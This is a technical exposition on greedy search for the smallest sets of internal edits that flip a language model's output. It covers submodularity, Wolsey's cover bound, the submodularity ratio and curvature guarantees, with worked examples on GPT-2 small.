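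The hardness results also describe how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and for a particular model it may be manageable. GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing them all is easy. For larger sets or finer units, exhaustive search soon becomes impossible, and a fast method can be guaranteed to work only if the network has some property that the worst cases lack. Adolfi and colleagues recommend identifying such properties explicitly, even if heuristics already seem to work, so that algorithms can use them and come with guarantees.

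## Diminishing returns and the classical guarantee for greedy search

Additivity is the simplest property that makes the smallest flip set easy to find. Effects are additive when each edit $i$ moves the score by a fixed amount $w_i$, regardless of which other edits are made, so $f(S)=\sum_{i\in S}w_i$. Taking the largest effects first gave the smallest set in the earlier example with edits A, B, C and D, and an exchange argument proves that it always does when effects are additive.

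We number the edits from largest effect to smallest and let $T$ be a minimum flip set with $m$ edits. If $T$ isn't the first $m$ edits, it lacks some edit $i$ among them and contains some later edit $j$. Since $w_i \ge w_j$, replacing $j$ with $i$ keeps the size the same and doesn't lower the total. Repeating the exchange turns $T$ into the first $m$ edits, which are therefore also a minimum flip set.

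The result still holds under some restrictions on which edits can be combined. For example, if a researcher allows at most two edited heads per layer, the best choice at each step is the edit with the largest effect among those the rule still allows. Mathematicians call a system of permitted sets like this one a matroid. Goundan and Schulz (2007), in *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization*, credit the general result to Rado (1957) and Edmonds (1971).

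But additivity isn't enough if there is more than one threshold. Suppose the same edits must flip the answer on two prompts, and the original answer leads by 1.0 on each. Edit a moves both scores by 0.6, b moves only the first by 1.0, and c moves only the second by 1.0. On each prompt the effects add. To combine the prompts into one score, count the progress on each only up to its lead:

$$f(S)=\min\{f_1(S),\,1.0\}+\min\{f_2(S),\,1.0\}.$$

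Unlike an ordinary average, this score reaches $\tau = 2.0$ exactly when both answers flip.

| Edits in force | Counted on prompt 1 | Counted on prompt 2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| b | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| c | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a, b | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| a, c | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| b, c | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| a, b, c | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Forward selection picks a first because its effect, 1.2, is the largest of any single edit. It then has to add both b and c, so it ends with three edits even though {b, c} is enough. Deleting a afterwards leaves {b, c}.

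### Diminishing returns

Edit b adds 1.0 on its own but only 0.4 after a. An effect function is submodular if gains only ever shrink in this way as the set grows:

$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\;\ge\; f(B\cup\{x\})-f(B)\qquad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B \text{ and } x\notin B.$$

To check whether $f$ is submodular, it is enough to compare sets that differ by one edit. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2017) also uses this form of the definition. If the Taylor expansion of $f$ stopped at second order, $f$ would be submodular exactly when no pair of edits had a positive interaction term. Additive functions are also submodular, because the gain from each edit doesn't depend on which other edits are in the set.

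Diminishing returns occur when several edits supply the same missing information, because after the first edit the others have little left to add. They also occur when separate contributions add up inside the network but the score levels off as the total grows. The dominating-set network in the previous section also has diminishing returns when the score is the number of AND neurons switched off.

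Both guarantees below rest on one inequality. If $f$ is monotone as well as submodular, then for any two sets $S$ and $T$

$$f(T)\;\le\; f(S)+\sum_{j\in T\setminus S}\bigl[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

We can see why by adding the missing members of $T$ to $S$ one at a time. The final set contains $T$, so by monotonicity its effect is at least $f(T)$. By submodularity, each edit adds no more at its turn than it would if added to $S$ directly. So if some set of $m$ edits beats the current set by $r$, at least one of those edits would gain at least $r/m$ if added next. Greedy search picks the edit with the largest gain, so its next step gains at least that much.

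### The guarantee for a fixed budget

Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the largest effect that any $k$ edits can have, and let $S_i$ be the set that forward selection holds after $i$ steps. The shortfall is $\mathrm{OPT}-f(S_i)$. Some edit in the best set would remove at least $1/k$ of it, and forward selection picks an edit at least as good. So each step multiplies the shortfall by at most $1-1/k$, and after $k$ steps

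$$\mathrm{OPT}-f(S_k)\;\le\;\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)^{k}\mathrm{OPT}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{e}.$$

Forward selection therefore achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible effect. The guarantee is higher for small budgets, at 75% for two edits and 67% for five. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved these bounds in 1978. Goundan and Schulz report that greedy search can do as badly as the bound allows, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than $1-1/e$ for all budgets unless P = NP.

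More computation buys a better guarantee. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analyze a search that tries every set of $q$ elements as a starting point and completes each one greedily. Its guaranteed share of the optimum is

$$1-\frac{k-q}{k}\Bigl(\frac{k-q-1}{k-q}\Bigr)^{k-q},$$

and they prove that no algorithm whose number of computations grows at the same rate, $n^{q+1}$ for $n$ candidates, can guarantee more. For five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the formula gives the following figures.

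| Starting points | Model runs | Guaranteed share of the best effect |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set only | 710 | 67% |
| Every single head | about 82,000 | 75% |
| Every pair of heads | about 4.4 million | 82% |
| Every set of five (exhaustive search) | about 481 million | 100% |

### From a budget to a threshold

A guaranteed share of the best effect doesn't by itself solve the flip-set problem, which requires the effect to reach $\tau$. Let $m$ be the size of the minimum flip set. Each greedy step closes at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap to $\tau$, so after $i$ steps the gap is at most $\tau e^{-i/m}$. *Bicriteria Approximation Algorithms for the Submodular Cover Problem* (Chen and Crawford, 2023) states that greedy search reaches $(1-\varepsilon)\tau$ with about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times the minimum number of elements. For example, reaching 99% of the threshold takes at most about 4.6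 times the minimum.

But a set that gets 99% of the way leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose, then, that $m'$ edits could reach a higher target, $1.1\tau$. By the same calculation, forward selection reaches $\tau$ itself after at most $m'\ln 11 \approx 2.4\,m'$ edits, rounded up. This guarantee is useful if a small set flips the answer with a margin, but it doesn't limit how many more edits forward selection needs than a minimum set that only just succeeds.

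Wolsey (1982), in *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem*, gave a bound for reaching the target exactly. Wolsey's problem asks for the cheapest set that attains the largest possible value of $f$, the value for all the elements together. A flip set usually needs much less than that, so the bound applies only after replacing $f$ with the capped function

$$g(S)=\min\{f(S),\,\tau\}.$$

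The largest value of $g$ is $\tau$, so reaching it means flipping the answer. Capping also preserves the two properties that the proof needs, monotonicity and submodularity. Monotonicity is immediate. For submodularity, take $A\subseteq B$ and an edit $x$. If $B$ has reached $\tau$, adding $x$ to it gains nothing. Otherwise the capped gain is the smaller of the ordinary gain and the distance left to $\tau$, and both are at least as large at $A$ as at $B$. Chen and Crawford use the same cap. *k-Submodular Cover Problem with a Matroid Constraint* (2026) also uses it, for a more general problem in which each chosen element receives one of $k$ labels, much as each edited unit could be either zeroed or patched. Forward selection doesn't have to change, because the edit with the largest ordinary gain also has the largest capped gain.

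Suppose forward selection reaches $\tau$ at step $\ell$. Wolsey's bound, in the form that uses the outcome of the run, is

$$\frac{\ell}{m}\;\le\;1+\ln\frac{\tau}{\tau-f(S_{\ell-1})}.$$

The denominator is what was still missing just before the last edit. When all edits cost the same, the proof takes one line. After $\ell-1$ steps at most $\tau e^{-(\ell-1)/m}$ was missing, so

$$\ell-1\;\le\; m\,\ln\frac{\tau}{\tau-f(S_{\ell-1})},$$

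and adding 1 to both sides gives a slightly stronger result than the bound, since $m \ge 1$.

In the example with a, b and c, the second edit brought the score to 1.6, which is 0.4 short of 2.0. The ratio is therefore $1+\ln(2.0/0.4)\approx 2.61$. The search used three edits, so the minimum is at least $3/2.61\approx 1.15$, which rounds up to two. The set {b, c} has two edits, so it is a smallest set.

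### Why the cap matters

Leaving out the cap can produce a false certificate. Suppose the table above gives the values of a single effect function, and we add 60 edits that each contribute 0.3 regardless of which others are in force. All the edits together now have an effect of 20.0. Forward selection still picks a, b and c because each of their gains exceeds 0.3. The minimum is still {b, c}. Without the cap, the formula becomes $1+\ln\bigl(20.0/(20.0-1.6)\bigr)\approx 1.08$. That would certify a minimum of at least $3/1.08\approx 2.8$, and hence three edits, when two are enough.

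*Minimal Actuator Placement with Optimal Control Constraints* (Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues, 2015) makes this mistake. The paper looks for the fewest inputs that let a controller steer a system within an energy limit, but its ratio measures the remaining distance to the energy needed with every input in use, rather than to the limit. The energy function may have special properties that make the result hold, but submodularity alone doesn't justify it.

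Other statements of Wolsey's bound don't depend on the run. Hellerstein, Kletenik and Parthasarathy (2021) give it as $1+\ln(Q/\eta)$, where $Q$ is the largest value and $\eta$ is the smallest gap between $Q$ and any lower value that some set attains. Gupta and Levin (2025), in *The Online Submodular Cover Problem*, give $1+\ln(f_{\max}/f_{\min})$, where $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest nonzero marginal gains. For a, b and c, the two formulas give 2.61 and 2.10. On a real network, a researcher would have to know the effects of a vast number of sets to calculate either one. Both bounds can also be very loose for a continuous score like a logit difference. If any set of edits falls 0.001 short of a threshold of 2.0, the first formula gives 8.6, even if the search never reaches that set.

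### Certifying a lower limit on the minimum

Wolsey's ratio uses only some of the information in the gains measured during forward selection. At any stage $S$, the inequality behind the proofs implies that $m$ edits can add no more than the sum of the $m$ largest current gains. The minimum flip set therefore has at least as many edits as the number of largest gains needed to cover what is still missing. Computing this lower bound takes no further model runs, because the search has already measured the gains. Each stage gives such a bound, and the highest one can be used.

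Suppose the largest single effects are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and $\tau=3.0$. The first four sum to 2.9, so no set of four edits can flip the answer. If forward selection finds a flip set of six, the minimum is five or six. Applying this check at every stage gives a bound at least as strong as Wolsey's ratio, whose proof uses only the largest gain at each step. When applied to the empty set, before any edits are chosen, the check doesn't need monotonicity, because submodularity alone guarantees that a set's effect is at most the sum of its members' separate effects.

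Such a certificate relies on the assumption of diminishing returns. If two edits with small separate effects had a large joint effect, four edits might be enough after all, and measuring each edit on its own would not reveal this.

Diminishing returns can also reduce the number of evaluations the search needs. An edit's earlier gain is an upper limit on its present gain, so the search can skip re-evaluating any edit whose earlier gain is below the best current gain found so far. Chen and Crawford analyze a version that accepts every edit whose gain exceeds a threshold, rather than only the best one, then lowers the threshold slightly and goes through the candidates again. For $n$ candidates, it reaches $(1-\varepsilon)\tau$ after a number of evaluations proportional to $(n/\varepsilon)\log(n/\varepsilon)$, using at most $\ln(2/\varepsilon)+1$ times the minimum number of edits.

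### How far greedy search can miss

Deleting a superfluous edit fixed the small example, but deletion doesn't always help. Suppose we want to flip 62 prompts, split into two groups of 31. Edit p flips every prompt in the first group, and edit q flips every prompt in the second. Five other edits flip 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 prompts. Each of the five flips equal numbers from both groups, and no two of them flip the same prompt. A prompt flips if at least one of its edits is applied, so the number of flipped prompts is monotone and submodular.

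Forward selection first takes the edit that flips 32 prompts, since p and q flip only 31 each. That leaves 15 prompts in each group, so p and q would each add 15, but the next of the five edits adds 16. The search keeps choosing from the five edits for the same reason, and it ends with all five instead of p and q. A deletion pass removes nothing, because each of the five flips prompts that the other four don't.

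Each time the number of prompts doubles again, forward selection picks one more edit, while the minimum stays at two. With about a million prompts, it picks 19. Wolsey's bound allows this logarithmic growth. For 62 prompts, the bound limits the ratio of the greedy set's size to the minimum to $1+\ln(62/2)\approx 4.4$, and the actual ratio is 2.5.

This is an instance of set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. No efficient algorithm does much better than greedy search on set cover in general. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) cites Dinur and Steurer's result that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of $(1-o(1))\ln Q$, where $Q$ is the number of elements to cover and $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. This rules out a guarantee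 of $0.99\ln Q$, for example. Greedy search guarantees $1+\ln Q$, so a method with a much better guarantee has to exploit something more specific about the network than diminishing returns.

### What happens when a premise fails

The guarantees assume that $f$ is monotone and submodular and that the search ranks the current gains correctly. Without monotonicity, greedy search may never find a flip set. Suppose a patch on a late unit moves the score by 1.1 and cuts off all influence from two earlier units. Editing each earlier unit contributes 1.0, but only if the late patch is absent. This function is submodular but not monotone, because adding the late patch to the other two edits lowers the effect from 2.0 to 1.1. With $\tau=2.0$, forward selection takes the late patch first and then can't increase the effect any further. With ten such earlier units and $\tau=10$, it would stop at 11% of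 the threshold.

Chen and Crawford note that the standard greedy algorithm has no useful guarantee for submodular functions that aren't monotone. They cite a proof by Crawford that no algorithm limited to a polynomial number of evaluations can guarantee even half the threshold $\tau$. Their method builds a shortlist by making passes through the candidates, then solves the fixed-budget problem exactly on that shortlist. It gets as close to $\tau$ as desired, using a set whose size is at most proportional to the minimum size divided by $\varepsilon$, but the exact step may take exponential time.

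Without submodularity, the first step of the proofs fails because there may be no single edit that makes progress, as in the search for planned rhymes. Partial guarantees remain if the gains from making each edit alone add up to at least a fixed fraction of the gain from making the edits together. Elenberg and colleagues call this fraction the submodularity ratio. Only measurement can show whether a trained network satisfies either condition.

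Errors in ranking are easier to allow for, provided they are limited. Suppose the edit chosen at each step has at least $1/\alpha$ of the best available gain. Each step then removes at least $1/(\alpha k)$ of the shortfall instead of $1/k$, and Goundan and Schulz show that the fixed-budget guarantee becomes $1-e^{-1/\alpha}$. For a threshold, the same change to the proof gives

$$\ell\;\le\;1+\alpha\, m\,\ln\frac{\tau}{\tau-f(S_{\ell-1})}.$$

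| α | Guaranteed share of the best effect | Edits needed to reach 90% of τ, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact ranking) | 63% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 39% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 22% | 9.2 |

The value of $\alpha$ can be larger than the error in any one estimate. If every estimate lies between half and twice the true gain, the search may overestimate a weak edit's gain by a factor of two and underestimate the best edit's gain by the same factor. The chosen edit may then have only a quarter of the best gain, so $\alpha$ is 4.

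An error of fixed size does more harm near the end of the search, when the gains are small. If each estimate can be off by 0.1 logits, the chosen edit may gain 0.2 logits less than the best one. That hardly matters when the best gain is 2.0, but when the best gain is only 0.2, the chosen edit may contribute nothing. *Submodular Cost Submodular Cover with an Approximate Oracle* (2019) derives a cover bound for an effect function known only approximately, and that bound also holds only when the error is small enough.

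Attribution patching doesn't guarantee any finite $\alpha$, because the flat stretches described earlier can make it miss even the edit with the largest effect. One-shot ranking can return far too many edits even if its initial scores are exact, because it never updates them. Suppose a hundred edits supply the same information, so that applying one or more of them adds 1.0 logits in total, and another edit independently adds 0.9. With $\tau=1.9$, two edits are enough, and forward selection finds such a pair. One-shot ranking takes all hundred duplicates first and returns 101 edits.

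## Guarantees when diminishing returns hold only approximately

Greedy search keeps a weaker guarantee if adding several edits together never increases the effect by more than a fixed multiple of the total increase from adding each one separately. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, showed this for the problem of choosing a few variables to predict another by linear regression, where $f(S)$ is the share of the variance that the variables in $S$ explain. The same argument works for any monotone effect function.

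### The submodularity ratio

Suppose the edits in a set $L$ are in force, and we consider adding a group $T$ of further edits. We can compare what the members of $T$ gain when added to $L$ one at a time with what they gain all together:

$$\frac{\sum_{x\in T}\bigl[f(L\cup\{x\})-f(L)\bigr]}{f(L\cup T)-f(L)}.$$

The submodularity ratio $\gamma_{U,k}$ is the smallest value of this fraction over every $L$ inside a given set $U$ and every $T$ of at most $k$ edits outside $L$, excluding any $T$ with no joint gain. We write $\gamma$ when $U$ and $k$ are clear. The fraction is always 1 when $T$ has one edit, so $\gamma$ is at most 1. It equals 1 for every $U$ and $k$ exactly when $f$ is submodular.

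Suppose edit a has an effect of 0.8 on its own, and edits b and c each have an effect of 0.6. The pairs {a, b} and {a, c} each have an effect of 1.4, {b, c} has an effect of 2.0, and all three together have an effect of 2.4. The table gives the ratios for groups of two, leaving out rows that repeat another row with b and c swapped.

| In force | Added | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain | Ratio |
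|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a, b | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| nothing | b, c | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| a | b, c | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| b | a, c | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.22 |

For $k=2$, $\gamma$ is 0.60. Forward selection picks a and then b or c, for a total effect of 1.4, or 70% of the effect of {b, c}. If $\tau = 2.0$, forward selection needs all three edits, although b and c alone are enough.

The classical proof for a fixed budget needs only one change. The separate gains of the best set's missing members sum to at least $\gamma$ times the shortfall, so one of them removes at least $\gamma/k$ of it instead of $1/k$. With $\mathrm{OPT}$ again standing for the largest effect of any $k$ edits, forward selection therefore has

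$$f(S_k)\;\ge\;\Bigl[1-\Bigl(1-\frac{\gamma}{k}\Bigr)^{k}\Bigr]\mathrm{OPT}\;\ge\;(1-e^{-\gamma})\,\mathrm{OPT}.$$

For the three edits, this guarantees 51% of the best effect. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the classical guarantee of $1-1/e$. If ranking errors mean the chosen edit may have only $1/\alpha$ of the best available gain, the exponent becomes $-\gamma/\alpha$, so halving $\gamma$ weakens the guarantee as much as doubling $\alpha$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=2$, the guarantee is 22%.

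When $\gamma$ is close to zero, greedy search can do very badly. In one version of a three-variable regression that Elenberg and colleagues construct, the variables separately explain 0%, 1% and 4% of the variance. The two weakest together explain all of it, and the ratio for that pair is 0.01. Forward selection takes the 4% variable, then the 1% variable, and explains only 4.9%.

Greedy search can do much better than $\gamma$ guarantees. Das and Kempe compared forward selection with exhaustive search on two real data sets with at most 29 candidate variables. The ratio was below 0.4 in most cases, which guarantees less than roughly 33% of the best fit, yet forward selection was optimal or close to it. Part of the difference between the guarantee and the result comes from groups of variables that would add little to the fit. If adding a group would raise the current fit by at most 20%, the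 search is already within a factor of 1.2 of the fit with that group added, however low the ratio. Leaving such groups out of the calculation raised the smallest ratio to at least 0.8.

### Bounding the ratio by curvature

Elenberg and colleagues extended the analysis from linear regression to any smooth score with adjustable strengths. As before, let $F(t)$ be the score when edit $i$ has strength $t_i$. In regression, the strengths are the coefficients. For steering, they are multipliers on the offsets. The effect of a set is now the largest gain available when its members can have any strengths and every other edit has strength zero:

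$$f(S)=\max_{t:\;t_i=0\text{ for }i\notin S}F(t)\;-\;F(0).$$

Two numbers describe how $F$ curves (the letter $m$ no longer stands for the size of the minimum flip set). $F$ is strongly concave with parameter $m$ and smooth with parameter $M$ if, for any two settings $x$ and $y$ of the strengths,

$$\frac m2\lVert y-x\rVert^2\;\le\;F(x)+\nabla F(x)\cdot(y-x)-F(y)\;\le\;\frac M2\lVert y-x\rVert^2.$$

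The middle expression is the distance by which the score at $y$ falls below the tangent plane at $x$. Strong concavity requires $F$ to bend downward at least a certain amount in every direction, and smoothness limits how sharply it bends. Both conditions are "restricted", which means that they need to hold only for settings with at most $|U|+k$ nonzero strengths. Elenberg and colleagues prove that then

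$$\gamma_{U,k}\;\ge\;\frac mM.$$

The proof starts from the fitted strengths of the edits in $L$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $F$ at that point. Its entries for edits in $L$ are zero, since otherwise a small change in their strengths would raise the score further. When the group $T$ is added, a change $v$ in the strengths gains at most $g\cdot v-\frac m2\lVert v\rVert^2$, which is at most $\lVert g_T\rVert^2/2m$, where $g_T$ contains the entries of $g$ for $T$. Adding a single edit $j$ with strength $a$ gains at least $g_j a-\frac M2a^2$, which reaches $g_j^2/2M$ at the best $a$. The separate gains therefore sum to at least $\lVert g_T\rVert^2/2M$, so the ratio of their sum to the joint gain is at least $m/M$. The bound with $M$ changes only one strength at a time, so $M$ needs to limit only the curvature along single edits.

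A small case shows how loose the bound can be. Take two edits with

$$F(t)-F(0)=g_1t_1+g_2t_2-\tfrac12\bigl(t_1^2+t_2^2+1.6\,t_1t_2\bigr).$$

The smallest curvature in any direction is 0.2 and the curvature along each single edit is 1, so $m/M=0.2$ whatever the gradients are.

| Gradients | Each edit alone | Both together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

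When the gradients are equal, the two edits have nearly the same effect, so returns diminish. Opposite gradients give the edits a large joint effect, but only at strengths of 5 and −5, compared with 1 and −1 when each is used separately. In a network, edits that strong could push the activations far outside the range in which this formula describes the score. The curvature bound always has to hold for the worse case, opposite gradients, which is why Das and Kempe's measured ratios were on average almost five times as large as the corresponding bound from the smallest eigenvalue.

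The bound is useless if two edits are exact duplicates. Raising one strength and lowering the other by the same amount then changes nothing, so $m=0$ and the bound on $\gamma$ is zero. Yet duplicates are a standard example of diminishing returns. If many of a model's heads can perform the same function, $m/M$ may be close to zero even though forward selection works well.

### Guarantees for three kinds of search

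Elenberg and colleagues analyze three ways of choosing variables. Each has a close counterpart among the searches for flip sets.

| Method for choosing variables | Closest search for edits | Guaranteed share of the best effect | Share for k = 5 if γ = m/M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious selection | One-shot ranking | γ/k | 10% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | Iterative greedy attribution with refitted strengths | 1 − e^(−m/M) | 39% |
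| Forward stepwise selection | Forward selection with measured effects | 1 − e^(−γ) | 39% |

Oblivious selection measures every edit separately at its best strength and keeps the top $k$. The separate effects of the best $k$ edits sum to at least $\gamma\,\mathrm{OPT}$, so the strongest single edit has an effect of at least $\gamma\,\mathrm{OPT}/k$. The selected set always includes that edit, and the others can't lower the total because $f$ is monotone, so the set's effect is also at least $\gamma\,\mathrm{OPT}/k$. Even with $\gamma=1$, this guarantees only 20% of $\mathrm{OPT}$ for five edits, because the top five may all be duplicates. If the curvature bounds hold, Elenberg and colleagues also guarantee at least $\frac34(m/M)^2$ of $\mathrm{OPT}$, which is 19% for the case in the table. One-shot ranking with attribution patching has neither guarantee, because it estimates the separate effects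 from gradients instead of measuring them.

Orthogonal matching pursuit computes the gradient at the current strengths, adds the edit with the largest gradient entry in absolute value, and refits all the strengths. Adding that edit raises the score by at least its squared gradient entry divided by $2M$. Among the missing members of the best set, the largest squared entry is at least $1/k$ of the total, so each step removes at least $m/(kM)$ of the shortfall. This guarantee depends on $m/M$ and not just on $\gamma$, because the search relies on the gradient to predict what an edit will gain. When $F$ is concave, an edit with zero gradient can't raise the score at any strength, which rules out the flat stretches that make attribution patching miss important units.

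At each step, forward stepwise selection refits all the strengths once for every candidate edit and adds the edit with the largest gain. Choosing five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way takes 710 refits, while orthogonal matching pursuit takes five refits and five gradient calculations. Orthogonal matching pursuit may still do nearly as well. In a test by Elenberg and colleagues with 200 correlated variables, it did slightly worse than stepwise selection, and both did better than oblivious selection.

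Random sampling can also reduce the number of evaluations. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a search that tests only a random sample of $(N/k)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ candidates at each step. On average, it still achieves at least $1-e^{-\gamma}-\varepsilon$ of the best effect. Choosing 50 edits among 100,000 neurons with $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes about 230,000 evaluations instead of 5 million.

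### How many edits the search needs

The earlier bound for small sets that flip the answer with a margin also has a version with $\gamma$. Suppose the best $k$ edits overshoot the threshold by a fraction $\delta$, so that their effect is $(1+\delta)\tau$. Elenberg and colleagues show that after $r$ steps, which may be more than $k$, forward selection has

$$f(S_r)\;\ge\;\bigl(1-e^{-\gamma r/k}\bigr)(1+\delta)\,\tau.$$

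The right-hand side reaches $\tau$ once $e^{-\gamma r/k}\le\delta/(1+\delta)$. The output therefore flips within

$$r=\Bigl\lceil\frac k\gamma\,\ln\frac{1+\delta}{\delta}\Bigr\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. For $k=5$ this gives the following limits.

| γ | Overshoot of 50% | Overshoot of 10% | Overshoot of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 120 | 231 |

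With $\gamma=0.1$, the guarantee is almost useless for GPT-2 small's attention heads. The model has 144 heads, so a limit of 120 edits covers most of them, and a limit of 231 exceeds the total.

The formula also holds when the $k$ edits are a larger set than the minimum flip set, and a slightly larger set may give a better bound. Suppose the best five edits overshoot the flip threshold by 1% and the best six by 20%. With $\gamma=0.5$ for both sizes, the bound is 47 steps using the five edits and 22 using the six.

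The ratio must hold at every set the search visits, and it can fall as the set grows, because a larger $U$ contains more choices of $L$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 for small sets and the overshoot is 10%, the limit of 24 edits is valid only if $\gamma$ is still 0.5 with 23 edits in place. If $\gamma$ has dropped to 0.25 by then, the limit rises to 48, which is valid only if $\gamma$ stays at 0.25 up to 47 edits. Elenberg and colleagues note that, because $\gamma$ can fall, the guaranteed share needn't approach 100% as the search continues.

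A low $\gamma$ also weakens the certificate that no smaller flip set exists. The largest current gains have to add up to only $\gamma$ times the remaining shortfall, so fewer of them are enough. In the earlier example, the certified minimum drops from five edits to four for $\gamma=0.9$ and to two for $\gamma=0.5$.

Calculating $\gamma$ exactly takes at least as much work as exhaustive search. Even with no edits in force at the start, the definition involves the effect of every set of up to $k$ edits, and measuring them all would already identify the best one. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, found the full calculation too slow for their experiments, in which they computed optimal solutions for at most 14 items. They instead used a version that takes $L$ only from the sets the search visits. This version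 is never lower than the full ratio and supports the same guarantee, but it still requires checking every group $T$.

### Generalized curvature

The submodularity ratio limits how much edits can help one another. Bian and colleagues combine it with a number that limits how much they can get in one another's way. Their generalized curvature, which we write as $\kappa$, is the smallest number such that

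$$f(L\cup\Omega\cup\{i\})-f(L\cup\Omega)\;\ge\;(1-\kappa)\bigl[f(L\cup\{i\})-f(L)\bigr]$$

for all sets $L$ and $\Omega$ and every edit $i$ outside both. In other words, $\kappa$ is the largest fraction of its gain that an edit can lose when other edits join the set. It is 1 if an edit can become worthless, as a duplicate does, and 0 if gains never shrink, which makes $f$ supermodular. Bian and colleagues prove that forward selection achieves at least

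$$\frac1\kappa\bigl(1-e^{-\kappa\gamma}\bigr)$$

of the best effect. As $\kappa$ approaches 0, this share approaches $\gamma$.

| γ | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 10% |

Low curvature improves the guarantee considerably when returns diminish, but very little when $\gamma$ is small. In the example with a, b and c, edit a gains 0.8 after b but only 0.4 after b and c, and no edit loses a larger share of its gain, so $\kappa=0.5$. Accounting for this curvature raises the guarantee from 51% to 56% under the slightly stronger form of the bound for exactly two edits.

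For every combination of $\gamma$ and $\kappa$, Bian and colleagues also construct a function on which greedy search does exactly as badly as that stronger form allows, so no better guarantee is possible from these two numbers alone.

In a footnote, they extend the formula to searches that take $r>k$ steps by multiplying the exponent by $r/k$. This is wrong for small $\kappa$. With additive effects, it would guarantee that $2k$ steps achieve twice the best effect of $k$ edits, which is false if only $k$ edits have any effect. With $\kappa=1$, the extension agrees with Elenberg and colleagues' result, so the earlier limits on set size still hold, but a low curvature doesn't improve them.

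### Whether networks meet the conditions

All of these guarantees require $f$ to be monotone. Refitting the strengths ensures this, because any added edit can be given strength zero, which leaves the score unchanged. Ordinary ablations and patches can't be turned off this way, so adding one can lower the score.

One remedy is to let the search leave some of its chosen edits unused, and define the effect of $S$ as the best effect of any subset of $S$. This function is monotone, and its smallest flip sets are the same size as the original ones, but it doesn't restore diminishing returns. In the earlier example, a late patch moves the score by 1.1 and blocks two earlier edits worth 1.0 each. With the late patch in the set, adding either earlier edit gains nothing, since 1.1 is still the best available. Adding both gains 0.9, because the search can then drop the late patch and reach 2.0, so the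 ratio is zero. Applying the patch at partial strength doesn't help here if the score changes linearly between no patch and a full one.

Refitting the strengths also changes the minimum that the greedy set is compared with. A fixed edit is the special case with strength 1, so the smallest flip set with free strengths can't be larger than the smallest one with fixed edits, and it may be much smaller. A bound relative to one minimum doesn't apply to the other. In the proof, the strengths can also take any value, positive or negative, which suits offsets better than a patch that ranges between the old value and the new one.

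Concavity is harder to justify, because nothing in training requires a network's output to be concave in the strengths of edits to its activations. A neuron that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold bends upward at that point. Suppose it outputs whatever part of its input exceeds 1.5, and two fixed edits each add 1.0 to the input. Neither edit alone changes the output, but together they raise it by 0.5, so the ratio is zero. The heads that carry planned rhymes in Gemma-3-27B behaved similarly. If the score is instead linear in a strength, $m$ is zero and refitting would push that strength toward infinity.

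Researchers could make the objective concave by subtracting a penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert t\rVert^2$ from the score. If the upward curvature of $F$ never exceeds $B$ and its downward curvature never exceeds $A$, a penalty with $\lambda>B$ gives

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda-B}{\lambda+A}.$$

For example, with $A=B=1$ and $\lambda=3$, $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. A set that reaches $\tau$ despite the penalty also flips the actual output. But the guarantee now compares the search with the best sets under the penalty, and a heavy penalty may count so much against strong edits that no set reaches $\tau$. The guarantee also requires proven bounds on the curvature of a deep network, and no finite bound exists where an activation function has a sharp corner.

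### Proved results for neural networks

No one seems to have proved a positive lower bound on $\gamma$ for internal edits to a trained network when the effect is the output score. The closest results concern a single layer or a much simplified network.

*Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) bounds the ratio for pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller. The method keeps $k$ neurons of a layer and refits the next layer's weights so that the next layer's inputs change as little as possible. In effect, the refitted weights replace each removed neuron with its best linear prediction from the neurons that remain. The effect function is the reduction in squared error, so the problem is a set of linear regressions and the curvature bound applies. The lower bound on $\gamma$ comes from comparing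 the smallest and largest factors by which the layer's activation matrix can stretch a combination of a few neurons.

Calculating this bound exactly is NP-hard, but the bound is above zero if every set of $2k$ neurons has linearly independent activations over the data. El Halabi and colleagues found that this condition held for the fully connected layers they tested. In some convolutional layers, where neighboring image patches overlap, it held only when they kept no more than about 1% of the channels. Greedy selection still worked well in those layers, so a bound of zero doesn't mean that $\gamma$ is zero.

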